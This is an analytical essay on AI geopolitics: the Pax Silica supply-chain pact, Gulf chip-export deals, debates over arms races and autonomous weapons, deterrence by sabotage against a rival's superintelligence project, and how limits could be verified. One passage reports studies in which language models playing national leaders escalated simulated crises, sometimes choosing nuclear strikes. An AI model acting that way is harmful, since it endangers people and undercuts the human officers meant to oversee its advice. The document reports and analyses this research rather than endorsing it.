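The American government openly compares AI inputs to oil. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that want AI supply chains to depend less on unfriendly suppliers. Asia Times quoted Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs it, as saying that the twentieth century ran on oil and steel and the twenty-first runs on compute and minerals.

ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven founding signatories of the Pax Silica declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) joined in January 2026, and the EU signed on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By August the declaration had 25 signatories. A separate 35-country statement on AI opportunity, from the same summer, is about spreading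 the use of AI. Helberg said the idea behind that statement was that governments should not see AI mainly as something to restrict, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

The founding declaration contains few firm promises. Its signatories encourage partnerships at every stage from minerals to software, say they will "endeavor to provide access" to technology for trusted partners, and recognise the importance of working together to protect sensitive technology (reproduced in Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025). The declaration sets no production quotas or minimum reserves, and it does not require anyone to help a member that loses its supply.

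Ten of the participants went a little further on 15 November 2026, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed that they want to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include the goods, software, materials and knowledge behind AI supply chains whose theft or transfer would give a hostile actor a military advantage or economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, power supplies and communications networks. They also proposed five working groups, on subjects including supply chain cooperation and security. The full text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) uses Trump's term "super intelligence", with a footnote explaining that for some participants this means artificial intelligence.

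According to Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?*, Helberg said the agreement would let members share information about where their supply chains need more suppliers. The IEA does something similar for oil, but its members have a treaty that specifies when to act on the information. Pax Silica's working groups would have to write such rules from scratch.

The group's membership is another difficulty. Byrappa, Buzna and Kováts, in *Pax Silica*, divided the AI supply chain into twelve stages and found that China had the advantage in five: mining, refining, older types of chip, basic packaging and testing, and final assembly. China refines around 85–90% of the world's rare earths. The group is stronger in chip design, design software and memory chips, but it depends on Taiwan for the most advanced manufacturing and on the Netherlands for chipmaking machines. Taiwan was only a guest when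 the group began, according to Real Instituto Elcano's *Pax Silica*. The Netherlands has since joined, but neither it nor Taiwan is among the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration.

Pax Silica is therefore a mixture of OPEC and the IEA. Its members could together restrict the supply of advanced chips, and they also want protection against shortages of the refined minerals they import. The Gulf members bring mainly money and energy. These differences give members something to trade with each other, but they also mean that a shortage would hurt some far more than others, which makes it harder to agree on a common rule for sharing supplies.

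### Energy and capital for chips

The Gulf agreements come closest to an old-fashioned oil deal, except that the Gulf states are now the buyers. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have the large amounts of electricity, land and money that AI data centres need, but they have to get advanced chips from American companies under American export rules.

In May 2025, the United States and the UAE set up an AI partnership and announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, the UAE's state-backed AI company, leads the project with American partners. The first part is a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, which involves OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. The UAE has also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States.

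Chip deliveries lagged behind the announcements. In July, fourteen months after the framework agreement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs American export controls, moved the UAE into the group of countries with the most favourable treatment. Sellers still need a licence to ship the most advanced chips to most buyers in the UAE, but not to G42, its cloud company Core42 or eight approved American companies. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) adds that UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry, can also buy them without a licence, but state-owned companies cannot.

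Saudi Arabia started level with the UAE but now has less secure access, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026).

| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Main state-backed buyer | G42 and Core42 | Humain |
| American approval in 2025 | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips or the equivalent | The same |
| Present access | No licence needed | Under licence |
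| How it could end | Expires in April 2027 unless renewed, or unless the buyers become American companies | Washington can revoke the licence for a product or user |

June Park, a political economist, attributed the gap partly to the UAE's closer defence ties with the United States and partly to an American export control officer stationed there, who works with local authorities against smuggling. She did not think business links with China explained the difference, because both countries have them.

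One clause in a long regulation sets the condition that G42 and Core42 "become US companies", and nobody seems to know what it means. It might require only registration in an American state, or it might require the sale of a majority of the shares. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) cites export control specialists who said they had never seen such a condition. Park expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the exemption without restructuring the company.

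The history of oil suggests why a supplier might want ownership. Western oil companies once had strong bargaining power in the Gulf because only they could find and pump the oil. After they drilled the wells, the host governments needed them less and demanded better terms. By 1980, Saudi Arabia had taken full ownership of Aramco, the American oil consortium there. The economist Raymond Vernon named this pattern the obsolescing bargain in 1971.

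Chips in Abu Dhabi pose a similar risk to Washington, which can't physically take them back if relations worsen. But while a well can produce for decades, a chip falls behind within a few years, and the UAE would then need American permission to buy the next generation. Chips make a poor reserve because they become outdated so quickly, but this protects the supplier in an access deal as long as no other country sells chips that are nearly as good.

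The buyers have some power too. American companies want Gulf electricity and investment, and Gulf funds already own shares in leading American AI developers. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the region gains autonomy by making itself part of America's computing network. The close relationship has also caused suspicion, and Democrats in Congress have asked whether an Abu Dhabi company's purchase of 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture influenced the chip approvals. If the Gulf's access to chips depends on Trump's goodwill, it may end when he leaves office.

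Like oil supplies, data centres have also become targets in war. In the First World War the British burned oil fields and the Germans torpedoed tankers. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, strikes hit two of Amazon's data centre sites in the UAE, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked another in Bahrain because it helped American intelligence. Six months later Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its UAE zones. The Abu Dhabi campus would be a very large target. At full size it could draw power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported in September that the government was quietly reconsidering how and where to build the campus.

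## The case that AI is a general-purpose technology and neither comparison fits

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that AI is closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to any particular weapon. Economists call such inventions general-purpose technologies, because they change many sectors as they spread. Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, thinks it is a mistake to assume, as the comparisons with missiles, uranium and oil all do, that AI depends on some object that governments can count, guard or sell.

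Nuclear fission has two main uses, bombs and power stations, and Horowitz and Kahn point out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI already helps people write software, read X-rays and answer customers' complaints. Horowitz and Kahn expect that even armies will mostly use it for things other than weapons, such as predicting when an engine will need repair.

A country benefits from a general-purpose technology by using it in thousands of places, so inventing it first matters less than adopting it widely. Ding and Dafoe apply this idea to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2021), with electricity as their example. Over several decades, electricity gave militaries radios, searchlights, submarine batteries and better factories rather than one decisive weapon, and countries with strong civilian electrical industries had the advantage.

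If AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, there is nothing suitable to cap, hoard or embargo. A government in 1900 could have counted a rival's power stations, but those stations powered homes and trams as well as shipyards. The rival would not have agreed to a cap on them because it would have held back its whole economy. An embargo on generators would have encouraged the rival to build its own, and hoarding generators would have been pointless because the gains came from using them.

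### Machine tools and the rise of the United States

Jeffrey Ding tests the claim about national power in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. In an interview with The Wire China, he said that general-purpose technologies keep improving and have many uses. Their benefits arrive slowly, partly because people first have to learn new skills.

One of his cases is the period from 1870 to 1914, when the United States replaced Britain as the leading industrial power. By 1913 the American economy was more than twice the size of Germany's, although Germany was a strong candidate under the usual theory that power goes to the country that dominates the newest industries. German firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes and were among the leaders in electrical engineering.

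Ding attributes the American rise to machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, which cut metal parts accurately enough to be interchangeable. American factories used them to make guns, then sewing machines, bicycles and cars. By his figures, American industry in 1907 used machinery more than twice as intensively as British or German industry. American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, though the country did not have the best scientists. American firms also adopted common standards for parts such as screw threads, which helped techniques spread between industries. Electricity came too late to explain the American rise, since electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1900.

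The United States also had plenty of land and minerals and a huge home market, so machine tools can't account for the whole gap. Ding's other cases are Britain's industrial revolution and Japan's challenge to the United States in the late twentieth century. Japan took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics, but computers spread more widely through the American economy, and Japan never overtook the United States. Three cases is a small sample, though it helps that the expected change of leader did not happen in one of them.

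Adopting a technology slowly can be disastrous for a country's security. According to an article by Paul Scharre that CNAS (2021) excerpted, China's share of the world's manufacturing output fell during the industrial revolution from roughly a third in 1790 to 6% in 1900, while Europe's rose from about a quarter to 62%. By 1914, Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land.

Ding thinks that political leaders pay too much attention to who invents the best AI, and that the United States is better than China at spreading new technology. Beijing seems to have noticed this weakness, as its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of over 70% for the use of AI agents and similar products by 2027. Software reaches users much faster than lathes did, so the long delays in Ding's cases may be a poor guide to how soon AI will affect the balance of power.

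### The dispute over "arms race"

Political scientists usually define an arms race as two rivals building up their forces unusually fast, each in response to the other. Scharre argued in 2021 that military spending on AI was too small a part of defence budgets to count as an arms race. Most investment in AI comes from companies seeking customers, and a better system for scheduling hospital appointments in China doesn't make Americans less safe. The phrase also suggests a finish line, but general-purpose technologies such as electricity don't have one. Many other scholars of military technology reject the label for similar reasons.

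They take the idea more seriously for some military uses. If one side's drones can choose a target in a second, the other side's human operators become a handicap, and both sides have a reason to take people out of the decision. Scharre worried that armies would put systems into service before testing them properly, for fear that the enemy would do so first.

Fujimoto and Benz illustrate this worry with an experiment in which researchers had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than hostile ones, but most models occasionally chose violence or a nuclear strike. A later study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour. Simulated crises can't show how often this would happen in a real command centre, where officers would see the advice before acting on it.

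It is hard to tell whether talking about an arms race makes one more likely. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested several messages about AI competition with China in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. On average, respondents mildly agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI and that it should cooperate with China to avoid a race. Most of the messages barely changed their answers, but a warning that a race could lead to catastrophic war reduced support for military investment. All respondents had first read that an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment could not measure the effect of the phrase itself. The evidence on policy is even weaker. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", but it might have chosen the same policies under another title.

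### Limiting uses

Horowitz and Kahn would regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and they prefer to work through existing institutions where possible. One of their models is the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets safety standards for flying but doesn't try to stop countries from having aircraft. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, also rejects traditional arms control for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. It proposes new arrangements instead, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications.

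Arms control has limited the uses of a general-purpose technology before. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe capped tanks and combat aircraft but not the engines that powered them. Inspectors could count tanks, however, which they can't do with software.

Diplomats have spent the most time on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. The person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Countries discuss these weapons in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already has a protocol on blinding lasers. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and others had blocked any move towards binding rules at the previous review conference.

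The talks got a little further in 2026. The chair of the expert group told a United Nations preparatory committee that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The group had settled on the elements of a possible agreement, but not on whether it would be binding. In October, 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted 156 supporters for the previous year's resolution.

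Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed starting those negotiations at the review conference in November. The United States and Russia were already preparing to oppose binding rules when the conference opened, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) named Israel as another main opponent. The convention works by consensus, so any one of the three could block a decision.

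On 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) noted that the experts can still recommend a binding protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest.

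Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty and would probably stay out of this one too. China has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify.

Two other efforts cover military AI more broadly, including its use in intelligence and planning. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. The same year, the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it promise to review the legality of their systems, test them, train the people who use them, and be able to switch them off if they behave in unintended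 ways.

| | Support | Main absentees or opponents | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons talks | 163 states called for negotiations in 2026 | The United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding rules | Existing humanitarian law, but no special protocol |
| REAIM summits | About 60 states in 2023 and again in 2024; 35 of the 85 present in 2026 | China in 2024; China and the United States in 2026 | Nothing |
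| US-led declaration | 58 states by late 2024 | China and Russia | Nothing |

The American declaration comes closest to what Horowitz and Kahn recommend, because it sets standards for using military AI without banning any weapon. It also shows how hard it is to agree on even a narrow limit. An early draft included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but the final version did not. Biden and Xi made that commitment separately in Lima a year later.

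Existing humanitarian law requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions, whether or not they use AI. But after more than a decade of talks, governments have not adopted a binding rule specifically for autonomous weapons. Limiting particular uses of AI avoids the problem of controlling the whole technology, but armies often place the highest value on the uses that most need limits.

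### Models that developers hold back

The electricity comparison fits the most capable models much less well. A few companies build them, on chips from even fewer suppliers, and in 2026 some of these companies began to treat their products as hazardous. In April, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations instead of releasing it publicly, because it was too good at finding security flaws in software. In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "critical" cyber abilities, and Axios reported that the company would let only a small group of testers use those abilities in full. Companies that sell explosives or dangerous pathogens have to vet their customers in this way, which sellers of electricity or engines seldom have to do.

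One reply is that OpenAI restricted a use of the technology, not the technology itself. The public version of Astra does ordinary work but refuses advanced hacking requests, which is roughly the kind of rule Horowitz and Kahn favour. But this works only while OpenAI keeps control of the weights. Someone with a copy could retrain the model to stop refusing, so this limit on use depends on controlling who has the model.

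If models slightly behind the leading ones are good enough for most purposes, as Horowitz and Kahn argue, rules for a handful of companies will also miss most of the uses that matter. Cyberattacks are probably an exception, because an attacker with a slightly better model may find a flaw before the defender has fixed it. Holding a model back for a few months gives defenders time to fix flaws, even if open-weight models later catch up.

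A general-purpose technology can also have dangerous forms. Governments let people buy electricity freely, but they license nuclear power stations. They could likewise let most AI spread and apply special rules to the few models with abilities such as advanced hacking. Horowitz and Kahn are right that a general non-proliferation regime for AI would cover far too much, but that is not a good argument against controls on those few models. Governments would have to keep revising which models the rules cover, since an ability that only one company's model has this year may be common the next.

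## Does a lead in AI last, and can rivals still strike a deal?

A country that falls behind in AI can safely wait if followers soon match whatever the leader can do. But if the leader can turn a short head start into a permanent one, waiting is dangerous, and the country behind may then refuse even a generous agreement. Nobody yet knows which is true of the most advanced AI, so governments have to guess when they bargain.

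### How a growing lead blocks a deal

In the example from the opening section, two states race for a prize worth 100. The leader has a 60% chance of winning, and racing costs each side 15, so the race is worth 45 to the leader and 25 to the rival. Any split that gives the leader between 45 and 75 is better for both than racing.

Suppose the leader keeps improving while the deal is in force, until its chance of winning a race is 95%. Racing would then be worth 0.95 × 100 − 15 = 80 to it, so it would reopen the deal and insist on at least 80. The rival would get at most 20, less than the 25 it can expect from racing today, so it refuses any deal now, even though some deals available today are better for both sides than a race. The leader may sincerely promise not to ask for more later, but nothing would force it to keep that promise, which is what Fearon calls a commitment problem.

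A smaller improvement does less damage.

| Leader's later chance of winning | Cost of racing, each side | Leader's later minimum | Most the rival can keep | Rival's value of racing now | Can a deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (no change) | 15 | 45 | 55 | 25 | Yes |
| 85% | 15 | 70 | 30 | 25 | Yes |
| 90% | 15 | 75 | 25 | 25 | Only just |
| 95% | 15 | 80 | 20 | 25 | No |
| 95% | 25 | 70 | 30 | 15 | Yes |

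The deal fails when the leader's chance of winning rises by more points than the two sides' combined racing costs. In the fourth row, the chance rises by 35 points and the costs total 30. In the last row, the deal holds despite the same rise because the costs total 50, which leaves the rival with less to gain from racing now.

Whether rivals can strike a deal also depends on how long the lead lasts. Suppose the prize arrives as 10 points a year for ten years, and the leader has its 95% chance in only two of them. In those two years it demands at least 8 points, leaving the rival 2. In the other eight it will settle for as little as 4.5, so the rival can easily get 3. The rival then collects 28 points in total, which is better than racing. If the lead lasts all ten years, the rival gets at most 20, and the obstacle to a deal returns.

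This assumes that the leader can't use its two years of strength to win for good, perhaps by disabling the rival's AI industry or its weapons. If it can, a brief lead is as bad for the rival as a permanent one.

A country that leads in AI might try to limit how it can use that lead against others. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that the United States could instruct its AI models never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a model without the same rule. He thinks the United States may be reluctant to go that far, and China would also need some way to check the instructions. A dominant United States might still leave China alone because subduing it wouldn't be worth the effort, but Chinese leaders couldn't count on that.

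The prospect of a permanent lead can undermine even a modest agreement. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers one in which two countries only warn each other about large training runs. If neither expects a small lead to last, both gain from fewer surprises. But if a lead could become permanent, giving warnings weakens the leader's advantage, so the leader has no reason to join.

The leader could also offer the rival knowledge. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a deal in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps the deal out of self-interest. When the rewards of coming first are high, though, the deal prevents a race only if the gap between the two sides is moderate.

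### How long leads have lasted

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. It gained surprisingly little from this monopoly. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. Some Americans called for a preventive war before the Soviet Union had its own bomb, but Truman did not start one.

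The monopoly also ended sooner than American intelligence expected. In July 1949 the CIA still thought 1953 was the most likely year for a Soviet bomb. Spies had given Moscow the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and Soviet physicists copied it for their first test. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord concluded that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas behind advanced AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

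Leads in AI have so far been much shorter than four years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model performance, estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from about four to fourteen months. In October 2025, it had estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones. The two estimates are hard to reconcile because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so I would not treat either as accurate to the month.

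Both figures predate the most capable models of 2026 and cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, so the American lead may be longer than public tests suggest, unless Chinese companies are holding models back too. Still, the figures fit Chris McGuire's view, reported by VOA, that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A government that believes this has less to fear from signing a deal but also more reason to keep racing.

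The United States has about five times as much computing power as China, a wider gap than the one in model quality, and American export controls aim to preserve it. A Chinese laboratory could close the quality gap by stealing a model, or narrow it by distillation, but at that ratio China could run only a fifth as many copies. Delaney thinks this shortage might keep China from competing even with the same models.

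The main reason to expect longer leads is AI that does AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call the fully autonomous version an "intelligence recursion". They quote Amodei's remark that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" and Altman's suggestion that AI might do a decade of research in a year.

If research ran at ten times today's speed, a country with a seven-month lead would make almost six years of progress, at today's pace, before its rival began to speed up. The rival would then speed up too and remain seven months behind, but each month of the lead would represent ten times as much progress as it does now. Research might speed up far less than this, because even very clever researchers need chips to run experiments.

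Even a state with an enormous lead might not win the whole prize. In the Perry World House collection, Fearon argues that advanced AI will not free anyone from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A defender can use decoys, keep its command systems off any network and add new ways to deliver its weapons, while the attacker can't rehearse a disarming strike in real conditions. A state with a huge economic and military advantage still couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. In the example, nuclear weapons would keep the leader's chance of winning well below 95%.

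Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Fearon's case seems stronger for systems like today's, but neither side has evidence about machines that vastly outperform human weapons designers. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the same collection as Fearon, adds that in a crisis a government may attack even if it is wrong to believe that its rival is about to gain a weapon that would undermine nuclear deterrence.

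### Deterrence by sabotage

A country that fears its rival's lead will become permanent could try to stop it from growing. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang predicted that states would threaten to sabotage any project that might give one country sole control of superintelligence. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoing mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could retaliate. Under MAIM, the threatened state instead disables the project before its rival can use it.

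In the example, sabotage can preserve the deal without defeating the leader. It has to either keep the leader's later chance of winning below 90% or make racing so expensive for both sides that a larger rise in that chance no longer ruins the deal.

Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims, with the United States as the leader:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (he gives this 70%);
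- China would then delay American development by at least six months through sabotage (60%);
- the United States would back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. They are one researcher's guesses. He thinks each claim is more likely than not to be true, but he expects the prediction as a whole to fail.

Sabotage is possible, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, because the largest data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most AI companies have weak security, and chip supply chains are fragile. Root finds that sabotage could become normal even without a doctrine. In his simplest model, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each has a reason to sabotage its rival whatever that rival does.

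A rival must notice a project before it can respond, and Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it reliably could in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Spies can watch chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter as much, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. If China bought chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. Washington might also never get another chance to respond if it missed a real breakthrough. Each side would have reason to hide its progress, and spying on a rival's project could help a country copy it.

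Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They want inspections to reduce them, and they expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. The reply is fair, but it doesn't make the threat effective, because a government can't deter what happens in a laboratory it can't see into, whatever the cause of the secrecy.

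Critics also doubt that anyone could say when sabotage was justified. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, a nuclear attack. Hendrycks proposes fully automated AI research as the trigger for MAIM. *Refining MAIM*, a MIRI essay that gives its author's views and not the institute's, objects that this is about the last moment anyone could react. Companies will probably hand research over to AI gradually, and no single step will look serious enough to justify an attack. The essay also argues that the plan is circular, because states would need inspections to know when to strike but would use the threat of a strike to get the inspections.

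Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line can deter rivals even if it is vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has brought down the power grid. Small early attacks could also show a rival where the line is. The grid example fits AI less well, though, because everyone notices a blackout, while automated research takes place on a company's own servers, where rivals may not see it.

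Even a well-timed attack might only cause a delay. The MIRI essay notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably hit only 11% of those within its reach. In war games the essay's author has seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other constantly, which slowed both countries without stopping them. A government that thinks its survival is at stake may accept delays, so its rival would have to threaten targets unconnected with AI. A delay might be enough for bargaining if it lets the rival catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the threat of attack would push states away from the riskiest methods and make them spend money on protection.

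Escalation is the most serious worry. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major wars with each other, and a missile strike on an American data centre could start one. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend responding in escalating steps, starting with mild sabotage. They regard the sabotage as self-defence against an aggressive bid for dominance, and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, and a country under attack is unlikely to accept that it was the aggressor.

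MAIM also works better if AI projects stay easy to disrupt. Delaney observes that its supporters should therefore oppose the highest level of security at AI laboratories. That policy would be at odds with a government's interest in keeping model weights away from criminals.

Mazarr, at RAND, proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage drives the race and makes it dangerous. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. If its rival did the same, neither country could gain as much from a breakthrough, so the leader's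 chance in the example would rise less, and neither would have to attack the other. This is more attractive than sabotage, but it depends on defences against weapons that don't exist yet.

### Close races and desperate laggards

A short lead makes a deal easier, but it can also make a race more reckless. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that compete to deploy a powerful technology before they fully understand it. In each round, a state can deploy the most capable version it can build, a weaker version that it understands better, or nothing. The more capable version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. Knowledge grows by chance, so the state that is behind may catch up, and a state that reaches the top level of knowledge can deploy safely.

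Whether a close race is more dangerous depends on the laggard's chance of winning and on enmity, meaning how much each state would mind losing. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to win, the laggard waits. If it then catches up, both states start taking risks, so a close race is more dangerous. When enmity is high and the laggard has a real chance of winning, it takes risks while it is behind. The leader may then take more risks too, to win before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard catches up, it takes fewer risks because it can get the same performance more safely.

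Hatz summarises only half of the model, the warning about closely matched competitors. The United States and China look more like the bitter rivals in the second case, with China a few months behind and far from hopeless. If so, a slightly longer American lead could make China more reckless, and only a very long one would persuade it to give up. Stafford and colleagues are wary of deliberately widening or narrowing the gap between rivals. They suggest reducing enmity, which never raises the risk in their model.

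Making a technology safer can raise the total risk of disaster. In one example with fairly low enmity, neither state uses the most powerful version of its technology while each use carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster. Once research brings that chance below about 17%, both states use it at every stage of the race, and the total risk goes up. Further safety improvements then bring the total risk back down.

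The model assumes that each state can see how advanced the other is and that both would rather lose than suffer the disaster. Arnold's objections make the first assumption doubtful. The second is false if a government believes it would not survive defeat. Such a government would probably take even greater risks.

### What would settle the question

The best evidence of whether a lead lasts would be how long followers take to match the first system that does AI research without human help. If Chinese or open-weight developers match it within about a year and can then use their own systems nearly as well, the leader's advantage is probably temporary. If the delay lengthens with each generation of models, the lead is probably becoming permanent. Public tests may not capture this delay, because companies can use a system privately for months before releasing it, so someone would have to compare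 the models inside the laboratories. The evidence would also come only after the lead had begun to grow, when the rival's best chance to bargain might have passed.

Some evidence could come earlier. If companies assign many more AI researchers to a problem and progress barely speeds up, the bottleneck must be a shortage of chips or slow experiments, and a recursion looks less threatening. Researchers could also give two teams the same model but very different amounts of computing power, and measure how far the team with less falls behind. That would show whether a stolen or downloaded model is enough to catch up.

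Military exercises could test whether AI helps to find missile submarines and mobile launchers. If AI could find them reliably, that would undermine Fearon's argument that nuclear weapons limit what a leader in AI can win, but a government that achieved this would have good reason to keep it secret.

The agreements a government signs are evidence of what it expects. On Daley's reasoning, a country that leads in AI and agrees to declare its large training runs probably doesn't expect a permanent monopoly. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the country may just be afraid of spies.

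## Can limits be checked without exposing secrets?

A government that turns inspectors away may be hiding a banned weapon, or it may only be protecting other secrets they would see. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that the need to protect such secrets is the main reason states sign so few arms control agreements. This problem is serious for AI because a data centre that could hide a banned training run also holds model weights, unpublished algorithms and perhaps the work of an intelligence agency.

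Coe and Vaynman apply Fearon's puzzle about war to arming, which is also more expensive for both sides than a deal would be. The usual explanation for the lack of agreements, fear of cheating, leaves open why states so rarely let their rivals inspect whatever they like. A state that is complying could prove it this way. With enough access, its rival would spot cheating at once, and neither side would have to trust the other.

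### How much monitoring a deal needs

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. Monitoring has to be likely enough to catch cheating to deter it, which they call the transparency requirement. But monitors also learn things that would help their own side in a war or an arms race, such as where the other state's weak points are. If they learn too much, their government does better by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. The security requirement is that monitoring not reveal that much.

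An example with invented figures shows how the two requirements interact, leaving aside the model's discounting of future gains. Suppose a deal is worth up to 30 more to a state than an arms race. A secret build-up costs the state 2 and, if it succeeds, leaves it 50 better off than a race would. With a 20% chance of success before the next check, the state gains an average of 0.2 × 50 − 2 = 8 by cheating.

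The state loses the 30 if the build-up succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapons, or if it fails and the monitors notice. If the chance of quick success is 20% and the monitors notice a failed attempt with probability *d*, the expected loss is (0.2 + 0.8*d*) × 30. This loss exceeds the gain once *d* is above about 8%. If the chance of quick success is 40%, *d* has to be at least a third.

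Suppose that monitors good enough to notice more than a quarter of failed attempts would also learn enough to plan effective sabotage. The inspected state then can't safely allow a detection rate above 25%. At that limit, a deal works against the slow build-up but not against the fast one, which would require more monitoring than the state can safely allow.

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. States can also avoid the risk of inspections exposing secrets when they can learn enough from spies and satellites, which don't need anyone's permission.

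### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three cases, including Iraq. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. To prove that it had suspended them, it would have had to open Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that both concealed weapons work and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

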